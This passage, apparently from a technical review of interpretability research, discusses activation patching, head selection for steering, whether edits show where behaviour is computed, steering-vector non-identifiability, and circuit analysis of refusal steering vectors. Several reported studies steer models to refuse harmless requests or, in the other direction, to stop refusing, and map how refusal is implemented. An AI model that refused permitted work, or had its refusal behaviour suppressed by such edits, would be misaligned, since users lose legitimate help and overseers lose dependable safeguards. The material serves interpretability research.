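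### Choosing heads to steer

Patching has a better record as a guide to editing activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested this on whole layers with function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as forming the past tense. The layers where patching best restored the right answer overlapped substantially with those where the vectors worked best. These were, for instance, layers 12 to 18 in a base Llama model and 14 to 22 in a Mistral model.

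A larger test concerned individual heads. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) extended patching to long responses. In one of their tasks, a model answers "What is truth?" once in prose and once in verse. They then run the prose prompt again with one head's output taken from the verse run, and compute

log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

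This extends the logit difference to whole responses, so no single token has to represent the style. If the value is −200 without a patch, a head that raises it to −187 when patched is a better candidate for steering than one that raises it to −198.

The other two tasks were to make a model refuse harmless requests and to make it less sycophantic, so that it would criticise a poem the user claimed to love. Each task had 50 pairs of prompts. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used activation patching, attribution patching and zero ablation to rank the heads of three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they ranked heads by how well a linear probe could detect the behaviour in them, and chose heads at random.

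They then steered the chosen heads in three ways: by adding a mean-difference vector, by overwriting the activation with a scaled average from the contrasting prompts, and with ReFT, which trains the edit. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. The table shows success rates for mean-difference vectors in one model, SOLAR-10.7B, and the average over all models, tasks and steering methods. Each figure is itself an average over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads:

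| | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Zero ablation | Linear probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 24% | 23% | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| Less sycophancy | 79% | 78% | 70% | 71% | 60% |
| Verse | 46% | 46% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Overall average | 40% | 40% | 26% | 34% | 27% |

Attribution patching did as well as activation patching with a fraction of the compute. Both beat the probes, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that a direction can detect a concept well but steer poorly.

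The low average for zero ablation also fits the first-order calculation. The estimated effect of ablation is −g · h, which includes everything the two prompts share, while a mean-difference vector adds only what differs between them. Still, with mean-difference vectors, heads selected by ablation scores beat random heads in all nine combinations of model and task.

The benefit of choosing heads well depended on the kind of edit. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made 18 comparisons for each steering method, covering three models, three tasks and two baselines (probes and random heads). At least one of the three causal rankings was significantly better than the baseline in 94% of the comparisons for mean-difference vectors, 78% for overwriting with an average, and 44% for trained edits. Counting a success for any of the three rankings inflates these percentages somewhat, but the same rule applies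 to all three steering methods.

This pattern helps reconcile the study with that of Hase and colleagues. A mean-difference vector is close to an average patch, so patching scores predict its effect well. With a trained edit, training can find a direction that works at whichever heads are chosen, so the location matters less. ROME also optimises its edit, and it changes weights instead of activations, so it resembles the patch used in causal tracing even less.

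The two studies also test different predictions. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ranked heads once per task, using all 50 pairs, and asked whether the top few were good places to steer. Hase and colleagues asked whether differences in patching scores between facts predicted which facts could be overwritten by editing a given layer. Patching scores could identify good heads for a task without predicting which facts a layer can overwrite. Neither study tried steering individual facts with untrained vectors and checking whether each fact's patching scores predict the best layer, which would separate the explanations.

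At the best settings, applying mean-difference vectors to fewer than 10% of the heads, chosen by causal ranking, gave a success rate of at least 94% in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and 64% in the ninth. However, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose these settings on the same 50 prompts that they used to measure success. On new datasets, the success rate fell to 40–80% for refusal, 20–80% for verse, and 10–30% for sycophancy.

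Localisation also helped in models that generate music. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) used patching to find the layers that control features such as tempo and vocals. In one model, Ace-Step, it identified two layers. The study scored steering by how much it increased the desired feature for a given amount of change to the rest of the music. Restricting mean-difference vectors to the selected layers raised the score from 0.075 to 0.104.

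But good control may not require localisation. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues added unscaled mean-difference vectors to every head, they often matched the success of steering a selected few. This makes sense because shifting every head by its average difference roughly imitates a run on the contrasting prompt. Steering only a few heads usually requires a much higher strength to have the same effect.

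Steering only the selected heads did not reliably reduce side effects either. Steering the smallest sets of relevant heads tended to lower MMLU scores most, while steering all heads at low strength barely affected them. However, steering all heads sometimes made responses less fluent or less relevant. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect localisation to matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once, but they did not test this.

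## Does a working edit show where, or along which direction, a behaviour is computed?

Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact through a model is little help in deciding where to overwrite it. Researchers also reason in the opposite direction: they edit a place, see a behaviour change, and conclude that the model computes the behaviour there. Written out, the argument is:

1. An edit at place P changes behaviour B in the expected way.
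2. If the model did not compute B at P, an edit at P would not change B in this way.
3. Therefore, the model computes B at P.

The argument is valid, and an experiment can establish premise 1, but premise 2 is false as stated. Suppose we subtract the unembedding vector for Berlin from the one for Paris, and add a large multiple of the result to the residual stream at the last position, just before the final normalisation. The model will then give Paris a higher logit than Berlin on any prompt, whatever the earlier layers did, but this doesn't show that the model looks up capitals at that point.

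The weaker premise that edits at the wrong place rarely work might still be true. A success would then be evidence that the place is right, and the strength of that evidence would depend on how much more often the edit works at right places than at wrong ones. Suppose we are initially 10% confident that P is the right place. If an edit works at 80% of right places and 5% of wrong ones, one success raises our confidence to 64%. If it works at 95% of right places and 90% of wrong ones, one success raises our confidence only to 10.5%. An edit that works almost everywhere is useful for control, but its success is almost no evidence of location.

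### Truthfulness in sixteen attention heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch tested how often edits work at places with no special connection to the behaviour. They started from inference-time intervention, an existing method that makes a model more truthful by editing a few attention heads. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of its 32 layers. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions.

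Wang and Veitch trained a linear probe on each head's output to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, and chose the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate. The edit adds a mean-difference vector to the output of each chosen head at every token the model generates. Language models trained as judges then scored the answers for truthfulness and for informativeness. Wang and Veitch multiplied the two average scores, since a model that declines to answer anything would score well on truthfulness alone.

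As a control, they built edits in the same way for 16 random sets of 16 heads. Edits at the chosen heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and those at random heads often had no noticeable effect. On this evidence, the weaker version of premise 2 seems to hold.

But the same activations determined both where to edit and what to add. If a probe does badly at a head, the truthful and untruthful activations there overlap, and the difference between their averages may be mostly noise. The edits at random heads might therefore have failed because the added vectors were poor, even though better vectors would have worked there.

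Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits. They arranged the answers in pairs, one true and one false, and used a preference loss called IPO. For each pair, let r be the amount by which the edit raises the log-probability of the true answer relative to the false one, compared with the original model. The loss is

(r − 1/(2τ))²

The experiments tested values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5. At τ = 0.1 the target for r is 5, so the edit should multiply the ratio of the true answer's probability to the false answer's by e⁵ ≈ 148. The loss penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short of it, which discourages extreme edits.

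Let x be the residual stream, o the combined output of all 32 heads in a layer, and W the matrix that writes this output to the stream. The trained edit changes x to

x + (a · o)Wb

The learned vector b determines what the edit writes, and the dot product a · o determines how strongly it writes at a given token. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch fixed the entries of b for all other heads at zero. For comparison, they also trained an edit of this kind on all the heads in the model, which gave answers that were almost always both truthful and informative. (They describe this as fine-tuning the entire model, though it changes only the attention output matrices.) The results were:

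| Heads edited | Mean-difference edit | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads with the best probes | More truthful answers | About as good as training all heads |
| 16 random heads | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as the 16 chosen heads |
| 1 random head | – | As good as training all heads in 5 of 24 cases |

Both kinds of edit used the same sets of random heads. The large advantage of the chosen heads therefore came from how the edits were built, not from a difference in what an edit at those heads could achieve.

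The single-head results are harder to explain by saying that 16 heads give an edit too much freedom. Five of the 24 heads worked alone, and none of the five had a high probing accuracy. If the 24 heads are representative, about 100 to 400 of the model's 1,024 heads would work alone, so none of them can be the place where the model computes truthfulness. The other 19 heads fell short, so location does matter for a trained edit to one head, but the probes did not predict which locations would work.

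With trained edits, the chosen heads remained slightly better than random heads only on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities of fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads could be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes. A model can rank a true answer above a false one while giving both so little probability that it would write neither. They don't regard the result as rigorous evidence of localisation, even in this narrower sense.

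How much the findings matter depends on what "computed at P" means. In the weakest sense, it means only that editing P can change B, which any successful edit shows trivially. In the strongest sense, P is the only place involved, or at least a necessary one. Anyone who wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads needs something close to the strong sense, because otherwise the behaviour could change through other heads. Wang and Veitch see no useful sense of localisation in which the right place is no better than a random one. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines the related assumption that changing the weights where knowledge seems to reside is an effective way to remove it.

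### Did the edits have too much freedom?

A defender of localisation could reply that training will find a successful edit almost anywhere if the edit is flexible enough. Success at random heads would then show that the optimiser is powerful, but it wouldn't tell us whether the original 16 heads were special.

The formula for the edit partly supports this reply. Only b is confined to the chosen heads, while a reads the output of every head in the layer. For a single head, b has 128 free entries and a has 4,096. The edit could therefore use any head in the layer to detect that a question invites a misconception, and then write its correction through the random head. "Editing a single head" restricts the part of the residual stream that the edit can write to, which has 128 dimensions out of 4,096. The five successful heads might be in layers where the relevant information is easy to read, and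 sorting the 24 results by layer would help to check this.

Wang and Veitch point out that a constant strength could replace a · o, but they kept a · o because they wanted the best possible edit at each place. Yin and colleagues used a constant strength when they trained vectors on 3% of a model's heads, and choosing the heads at random still gave most of the improvement. So an edit can succeed at random places without depending on the input, at least when it covers several dozen heads.

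The reply also supports the main point, because if a trained edit can succeed almost anywhere, its success at the 16 chosen heads is not evidence that those heads are special. They may still be special, but finding out requires an edit that would probably fail elsewhere.

A successful activation scalar supports a stronger claim about where a behaviour is computed than a successful steering vector does, because a scalar has less freedom. To first order, a steering vector can change the logit difference wherever the gradient g is nonzero. A scalar can do so only where g · h is nonzero, which means the activation h already present at P must itself raise or lower the logit difference.

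Limiting the size of the scalar makes the claim even stronger. Suppose that the wrong answer leads by 2 logits, that one head contributes 0.2 to the right answer and that another contributes 4. If contributions add, closing the gap requires α = 10 at the weak head and α = 0.5 at the strong one. With α limited to the range from −1 to 1, only the strong head can flip the answer. By contrast, a steering vector of a given length works equally well at either head if the output is equally sensitive to both.

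A scalar can't distinguish a head that computes something from one that only passes on what an earlier component computed, because g · h is nonzero for both. Many scalars acting together can also produce a large change from small effects. If 100 places each push the answer one way or the other by 0.1 logits, scaling each of them by 20% in the helpful direction shifts the logit difference by 2. The success of the whole set is then weak evidence about any one place. Stoehr and colleagues trained 456 scalars at once in their main comparison.

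A direct test would repeat the experiment on 24 random heads with one bounded scalar per head. If scalars worked at only a few heads, and patching had already identified those same heads, this would be much stronger evidence for localisation than the results from trained vectors. If scalars worked at none of the heads, the result would be hard to interpret, because truthful answers may require content that no single head supplies.

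### From places to directions

People make a similar inference about directions when they conclude that a model represents formality along a vector v because adding v makes the model more formal. Stoehr and colleagues got a different direction every time they retrained a vector on the same prompt, which casts doubt on this inference. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a general reason why behaviour alone cannot identify a unique direction.

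Their argument uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation. It has one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every entry. For a small strength β, the logits after steering are approximately

logits + βJv

Suppose the null space of J contains a nonzero vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on every logit. The same is true if we add any multiple of v₀ to v. Infinitely many steering vectors therefore have the same effect, so the steering vector is not statistically identifiable from the outputs.

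For example, suppose activations have three entries and the logits depend only on the first two. The vectors (1, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −40) then have exactly the same effect on the logits. Their cosine similarity is −0.89, however, so a researcher who compared them by direction would think they were near opposites.

However, all the equivalent vectors in this example have the same active part, (1, 2, 0), which is also the shortest vector with that effect. If we knew the null space, we could remove the inert part of any steering vector and interpret the rest. The argument is therefore a serious objection to interpreting the whole vector, but a weaker objection to the idea that the model responds to a particular direction.

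### Does the Jacobian have a null space?

The proof requires directions that have exactly zero effect, and typical models probably have none. Venkatesh and Kurapath give 50,000 tokens and 4,000 activation entries as typical sizes. Jv₀ = 0 is then 50,000 equations in 4,000 unknowns, and in general the only solution is v₀ = 0. They acknowledge in an appendix that the rank of J can be as high as the number of activation entries, which would leave no null space. They rely instead on J having a low effective rank, meaning that only a few directions have a strong effect and the rest have a very weak one.

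The proof allows v₀ to be arbitrarily long, but only a limited amount of a nearly inert direction can be added before the outputs change noticeably. If adding one unit of such a direction changes a logit by 0.001, adding 1,000 units changes it by about 1.

*Liar, Liar* (Gupta, 2026) shows why an added vector is unlikely to have exactly zero effect in the last step of the computation. When the vocabulary has more entries than the activation has dimensions and the unembedding matrix has full rank, as Gupta reports is the case in practice, adding any nonzero vector to the matrix's input changes at least one logit. A vector added at a middle layer stays in the residual stream, so it would disappear only if the responses of later layers cancelled it exactly.

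Normalisation creates some exceptions. The final normalisation removes almost all of a small change along the residual stream's own direction, but that direction differs between prompts, so a fixed steering vector can't match it on every prompt. GPT-2 has an exception that holds for all prompts, because its layer normalisation subtracts the average of the entries. Adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream therefore doesn't affect what any later block computes. The null-space argument is exactly right for this direction, which is one of 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model. The Llama and Qwen models that Venkatesh and Kurapath tested don't have this exception, because they use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average.

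The evidence for an approximate null space is much stronger. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how changes to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B reach the final layer's output. The stream has 4,096 dimensions, but the effective rank of this mapping was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole depth of the model. In OLMo, the full-depth rank fell from about 326 before training to about 42 late in training, so the narrowing is largely learned. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) likewise found that a few directions carry most of the effect from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

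These numbers are easy to over-read. The effective rank in the Llama measurement is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσ²

and σᵢ is the factor by which the later layers stretch direction i. With two directions stretched by factors of 10 and 1, the effective rank is 1.06, as if there were only one direction, yet the weaker one still has a tenth of the effect of the stronger. The measure describes where most of the squared effect goes. It doesn't count directions that the model ignores.

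Averaging over prompts can also hide a direction's effect. *Shaped SAEs* uses the average of the Jacobian J, so a direction that raises a logit by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the others has an average effect of zero, even though it changes the logit on every prompt. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging JᵀJ, which squares the effects so they can't cancel.

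Venkatesh and Kurapath report a rank of 57 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B, which would mean about 71 and 14 directions that don't affect the logits for every one that does. But they calculated these ranks from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, which measures how activations vary, not how the logits respond to them. Activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so this method would find a huge "null space" in any model of this width. Directions with little variance can also matter a great deal. The vectors that Cai and colleagues trained lay mostly outside the high-variance directions but still reproduced much of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

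A similar conclusion follows from a simpler argument that doesn't need a null space. Researchers who steer for formality usually measure formality, which is one number per prompt. To first order, each number constrains only one dimension of the steering vector, as with the vectors that Stoehr and colleagues trained on one prompt. With 100 prompts and a vector of 4,096 entries, at least 3,996 dimensions remain unconstrained, even if every direction affects some logit.

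More evidence can reduce this kind of ambiguity. The vectors (2, 3) and (2, −3) work equally well on a prompt with a gradient of (1, 0), but on a second prompt with a gradient of (1, 1), the first raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 1. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more prompts can't help because all prompts share the same null space. Their conclusion would follow if the null spaces coincided, but a covariance matrix of activations can't establish that they do.

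### What the perturbation tests measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested their claim directly in instruction-tuned versions of the two models. They built a mean-difference vector v for each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), using 50 pairs of prompts per trait. They then steered at the middle layer with either v or v plus a random orthogonal vector, and used classifiers to score the resulting text.

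They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the averages differ by 0.02, then d = 0.1. They treated any value below 0.2 as equivalence. In a further test, they compared v with the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which the activations vary most. The table shows absolute values of d:

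| Comparison | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| v and v plus a random vector: average over five traits, 10 random vectors each | 0.119 | 0.131 |
| The same with 50 random vectors: range of the five trait averages | 0.080–0.265 | 0.095–0.291 |
| v and the principal component: range over five traits | 0.073–0.230 | 0.005–0.252 |

Most of these differences are small. Two independent sets of 100 scores drawn from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average by chance, so the results with 10 random vectors are consistent with the random vector having no effect. With 50 random vectors, three of the ten trait averages were above the threshold of 0.2.

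But the random vectors may have been too short to make a difference. Each had a length of 1, while v kept the length the averaging produced, which the paper doesn't give. If v has a length of 10, adding an orthogonal vector of length 1 turns it by only 6 degrees, so the test compares two nearly identical vectors. If v has a length of 1, the addition turns it by 45 degrees, which makes the test much more demanding. Raising the steering strength doesn't change the angle, because it scales both parts equally.

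Even a random vector as long as v would be a weak test of whether the model ignores most directions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with any given direction. If formality depended on only one direction, a random vector would therefore leave the formality score almost unchanged, even if every other direction strongly affected something else, such as the topic or the length of the answer.

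It is also unclear whether the steering worked, because none of the paper's tables compares steered with unsteered text. If steering with v changed a trait by only d = 0.15, unsteered text would count as equivalent to text steered with v.

Venkatesh and Kurapath consider sentiment in Llama the most striking case in their comparison with principal components, because v and the principal component had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but produced similar scores. A principal component's sign is arbitrary, so the same calculation could have returned the opposite vector, which to first order would have the opposite effect. If these components shifted the traits as much as v is supposed to, we would expect some of the ten to shift them the wrong way and produce a large d. None did, and the simplest explanation is that neither kind of vector changed the scores much.

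An earlier version of the paper, which studied formality, politeness and humour with simpler word-based scores, also steered with the random vectors alone. They reached 96% to 102% of the efficacy of v, though they should have no effect if the model ignores them. Venkatesh and Kurapath took this as a sign that the random vectors steer as well as v does. The result is awkward for the theory, because either the random vectors steer and so are not in the null space, or they have no effect and, by this measure, neither does v.

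The same version compared logits directly, this time with random vectors as long as v. It reports the ratio

R = (change in logits when a random orthogonal vector joins v) / (change when a random vector replaces v)

R ranged from 0.49 to 0.90, and Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret values below 1 as evidence that orthogonal additions preserve the output. But replacing v makes two changes at once, since it removes the effect of v and adds that of the random vector. Suppose that v shifts the logits by a distance a, that any random vector of this length shifts them by b, and that these shifts are at right angles. Then

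R = b / √(a² + b²)

This ratio is below 1 whenever a is nonzero, whether or not there is a null space. It equals 0.71 when a steering vector and a random vector shift the logits equally far. The six reported ratios average 0.70. Solving for a/b suggests that v moved the logits 1.2 to 1.8 times as far as a random vector in Llama, and 0.5 to 0.9 times as far in Qwen.

Random vectors of equal length appear to change the logits roughly as much as steering does. Venkatesh and Kurapath allow for something like this when they compare steering to a steady wind and the random part to turbulence, which may carry similar energy without pushing any trait in a consistent direction. This plausibly explains why trait scores stay the same. But if the logits change, v and v plus a random vector are not equivalent in the sense of their proof, which requires identical logits. Cai and colleagues provide better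 evidence against a unique steering direction, because they trained several mutually orthogonal sets of vectors that all worked.

### Controls for place and direction

The most basic control for a claim about where a behaviour is computed is to repeat the edit at random places of the same type and depth. The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If the chosen heads beat all of 19 random sets, the probability of this by chance is 1 in 20, and reaching 1 in 100 takes 99 sets. Basile and colleagues drew their random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones, which rules out the layer alone as the explanation.

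This control isn't enough when the method of building the edit favours the chosen places, as it did for truthfulness. The researcher also needs to train the best edit available at each rival place, with the same number of parameters and equally careful tuning. Wang and Veitch used a learning rate of 0.0001 for all heads, 0.0005 for 16 heads and 0.002 for a single head, because edits to fewer heads benefited from a higher rate. With one shared rate, some rival places could have failed only because the rate didn't suit them. The comparison should also hold side effects equal, so that a place doesn't count as a serious rival if the answer flips there only after a very large edit that distorts everything else.

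For a claim about direction, the random vectors should be as long as v, and the experiment needs four conditions. These invented formality scores show two possible outcomes:

| | No steering | v | v plus random vector | Random vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Experiment B | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Adding the random vector to v makes almost no difference in either experiment. Only experiment A supports the claim that v has an effect on formality that a random direction lacks and that survives the addition. Experiment B shows no effect worth explaining. Also measuring the logits would show whether the random vector changes the rest of the output.

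Researchers should fit the vector several times, from different starting values and on different halves of the data. Agreement between fits is reassuring, but it may only reflect wording repeated across the prompts. When Braun put the same two instructions in every pair of prompts, the resulting differences agreed closely but did not steer more reliably. If the fits differ but have something in common, averaging them cancels much of the part that varied. If the average steers as well as the individual fits, the discarded part was probably not needed, and the average is a better candidate for the direction the model responds to. If it steers worse, the fits probably worked in different ways, and there may be no single direction to find.

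## What does a steering vector change inside the model?

Two steering vectors can have much the same effect on a model's answers even if they point in very different directions. To find out whether they also work the same way inside the model, researchers can add each vector at a layer and trace its effect from there to the output. They can do this with activation patching if they compare steered and unsteered runs on the same text, instead of runs on two different prompts.

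Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) developed this method in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, using refusal as the test behaviour because steering controls it reliably. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Their main vector is a mean-difference vector built from harmful and harmless requests, at one layer near the middle of the model. Adding it at every token makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

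### Patching a steered run

The two runs process the same tokens and are identical up to the steering layer, so every later difference between them comes from the vector.

Cheng and colleagues patched connections between components, such as from an attention head's output to a later MLP's input. Llama 3.2 3B has 124,441 connections from the steering layer onwards, so they used integrated gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one. The path between the unsteered and steered runs is easy to interpret here, because each point on it is the same model steered at a fraction of the full strength.

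A refusal is several sentences long, so a single logit difference can't capture it. Cheng and colleagues therefore generated a response with steering, then ran the model on that text both with and without steering. At each position, they took the most likely next token from each run. If that token is "cannot" with steering and "can" without it, the measure is the logit of "cannot" minus the logit of "can". They skipped positions where the two tokens were the same and averaged the scores over the remaining positions, which were about a quarter of the total in Gemma. They also repeated the procedure with a response generated without steering.

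Because the steered and unsteered runs share the same text, the scores measure only what the vector contributes at each token, given the words already written. They leave out the effect steering has by changing earlier words. For example, once a response has begun with "I'm sorry", those words make a refusal more likely even in the unsteered run.

### Different vectors, similar circuits

To find a circuit, Cheng and colleagues kept the connections with the highest scores, steered the model, and reset all other connections to their unsteered values. Like a patching score, circuit faithfulness measures what share of the gap in logit difference between the unsteered and fully steered runs the circuit alone closes.

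To reach a faithfulness of 0.85, the circuit needed 900 of 8,790 connections in Gemma (10%), 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama (11%) and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen (8%). The connections outside the circuit recovered almost nothing on their own.

In Gemma and Llama, they then trained two more vectors at the same layer, one by next-token prediction and one on preference pairs. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet for any two vectors, about 90% or more of the connections in the smaller circuit were also in the larger one. Each vector also kept most of its effect when it could act only through another vector's circuit. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

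This is possible if later components respond mainly to a part that the vectors have in common and hardly at all to the rest.

The experiment may exaggerate the agreement for two reasons. The model generated some of the training text for the other two vectors while being steered with the mean-difference vector, so the three vectors were not independent. Random circuits are also a weak baseline, since any vector that causes refusals must eventually act on the components that produce refusal words. A harder test would use the circuit of a vector for some other behaviour, added at the same layer. If that circuit also accounted for most of the refusal effect, the shared connections would be a general route to the output rather than specific to refusal.

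### Where a head looks and what it copies

Researchers divide an attention head into two circuits. The QK circuit sets the attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position the head can attend to. The OV circuit determines what the head copies, which is the weighted average of the value vectors, passed through an output matrix.

A steering vector can change either a head's attention weights or its values. Suppose that a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, and that their values contribute 4 and −2 to the logit difference before weighting. The head then contributes 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.4. If steering changes both weights to 0.5, the head's contribution falls to 1. If it instead raises both value contributions by 1, the head's contribution rises to 4.4.

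Cheng and colleagues first looked at where the strongest connections in each circuit lead. They took the top 100 in Gemma, 1,000 in Llama and 1,500 in Qwen:

| Connections leading to | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 0% | 8% | 6% |
| Values | 16% | 32% | 24% |
| MLPs | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| Unembedding | 34% | 8% | 14% |

Connections into queries and keys make up 69% to 81% of all connections in these models, but they are rare among the strongest ones. They are more common in the full circuits, making up 10% of connections in Gemma and about 44% in the other two models.

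The next experiment measured how much each half matters. Before generating each token, Cheng and colleagues ran the model without the vector and stored its attention weights. They then ran it with the vector but forced every head to use the stored weights. They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct effect, by subtracting it from the inputs to the values or the MLPs. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the steered models refused, along with the average loss when steering towards and away from refusal:

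| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full steering | 100% | 97% | 98% | – |
| Attention weights frozen | 97% | 86% | 93% | 8.83 points |
| Values frozen | 43% | 1% | 51% | 64.00 points |
| Direct effect on values removed | 65% | 11% | 81% | 47.00 points |
| Direct effect on MLPs removed | 71% | 47% | 38% | 45.17 points |

The losses are in percentage points. Freezing the attention weights removes about 10% of the full steering effect, and freezing the values removes about 72%. The losses can't be added together, because a signal that enters through the values may later pass through an MLP, and blocking either step stops the signal.

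The experiment shows that steering depends little on changing the attention weights. The weights themselves may still matter for refusal. The frozen weights come from a run on the same text, so the heads still attend to the tokens they normally would, including the request and any words of refusal already written.

### Reading a vector through an attention head

A short derivation shows how the vector can act through a head without changing its attention weights. Let hⱼ be the residual stream at position j apart from the added vector, aᵢⱼ the weight that position i gives to position j, and W the product of the head's value and output matrices. RMSNorm divides the steered stream by its root-mean-square size rⱼ and multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ. The head's output at position i is then

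Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (hⱼ ⊙ γ)W / rⱼ + β (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ / rⱼ) (v ⊙ γ)W

The second term is the vector's direct contribution. Since v is the same at every position, it factors out of the sum and leaves a single positive number in the brackets. The contribution therefore points in the direction of (v ⊙ γ)W, which Cheng and colleagues call the steering value vector and which depends only on the steering vector and the model's weights. The prompt affects only the contribution's size. If rⱼ is the same at every position, the size doesn't depend on which positions the head attends to, because the attention weights add up to 1.

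Suppose v = (0, 2), both entries of γ are 1, and the head's matrices turn (0, 2) into (1, 0). The head attends equally to two positions, with r = 2 and r = 4. At β = 1, the number in brackets is 0.5/2 + 0.5/4 = 0.375, so the contribution is (0.375, 0). Changing the attention weights to 0.9 and 0.1 makes the contribution (0.475, 0), which is longer but has the same direction.

The example also shows why the contribution can be interpretable when the vector is not. Researchers often interpret a vector with the logit lens, which multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens it makes more likely. If the unembedding vector for "forbidden" is (1, 0), its dot product with v is zero, so the logit lens shows no connection between v and "forbidden". But the head turns v into a vector that directly makes "forbidden" more likely.

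Something similar happened in Gemma. For the vector trained by next-token prediction, the logit lens gave tokens such as "httphttps" and "disambiguazione". After passing through head 1 of layer 16, the same vector favoured "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". This head gave similar words for the other two vectors. Some heads counteracted the steering. Head 6 of layer 17 had a strongly negative score, and its contribution made sense only after Cheng and colleagues reversed its sign, which produced words related to harm.

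These readings are somewhat selective, since the words shown come from lists of 20. The full list for head 1 of layer 16 consists mostly of words about forbidding or preventing something, but the list for head 7 of layer 17 includes "never" and "malignant" alongside "ciudad" and "riffe". Passing random vectors through the same heads would be a useful control. If head 1 of layer 16 often turned those into "prohibition" too, the word would reflect the head more than the steering vector.

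### Dropping most of a vector's entries

Cheng and colleagues also used the patching scores to find out which entries of a vector matter. For each entry, they averaged the gradient of the logit difference over the path from no steering to full steering, then set the entries with the smallest gradients to zero. For comparison, they dropped the same number of entries at random, or dropped those with the smallest values. The table shows the share of harmless requests refused with mean-difference vectors:

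| | Entries dropped | By gradient | Smallest values | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.7% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.9% | 93.5% | 52.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 96.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 87.8% | 100.0% | 92.5% | 5.0% |

Across the tests, the steering vectors kept most of their effect after about 85% of their entries were dropped in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. In Llama, this leaves fewer than 120 of 3,072 entries.

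Randomly removing up to about 40% of the entries in Gemma's steering vector reduced its steering performance only slightly. Cheng and colleagues infer that the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many entries. The same result would occur if the vector were stronger than necessary. For example, if the full vector shifts a logit difference by 8 and a shift of 3 flips the answer, dropping a random 40% of the entries leaves a shift of about 4.8, so the answer still flips.

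Making the steering vector sparser raised perplexity on a large collection of general text. Gemma's perplexity was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the full vector and 20.1 after dropping 83.7% of the vector's entries. Perplexity also rose in Llama and Qwen. Some of the dropped entries may have offset side effects of the remaining entries.

The three methods' sparse vectors shared more entries than expected by chance, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the methods converge on a small set of important dimensions. But the gradient measures how sensitive the model is to an entry, not how large the entry is. Three vectors at the same layer that produce the same behaviour will probably have similar gradients, so the selection would pick many of the same entries even if the vectors had little in common.

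### Vectors trained to reason

Cai and colleagues trained vectors to imitate models trained with reinforcement learning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) instead trained the vectors themselves with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. They trained one vector at a time, each for a single layer, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

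Vectors at different layers worked in different ways. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six maths tests was 14.3% without a vector. Adding a single vector raised it to 29.4% at the last layer, 36.9% at the second-to-last layer, and about 40% at the best middle layers. Fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 43.8%.

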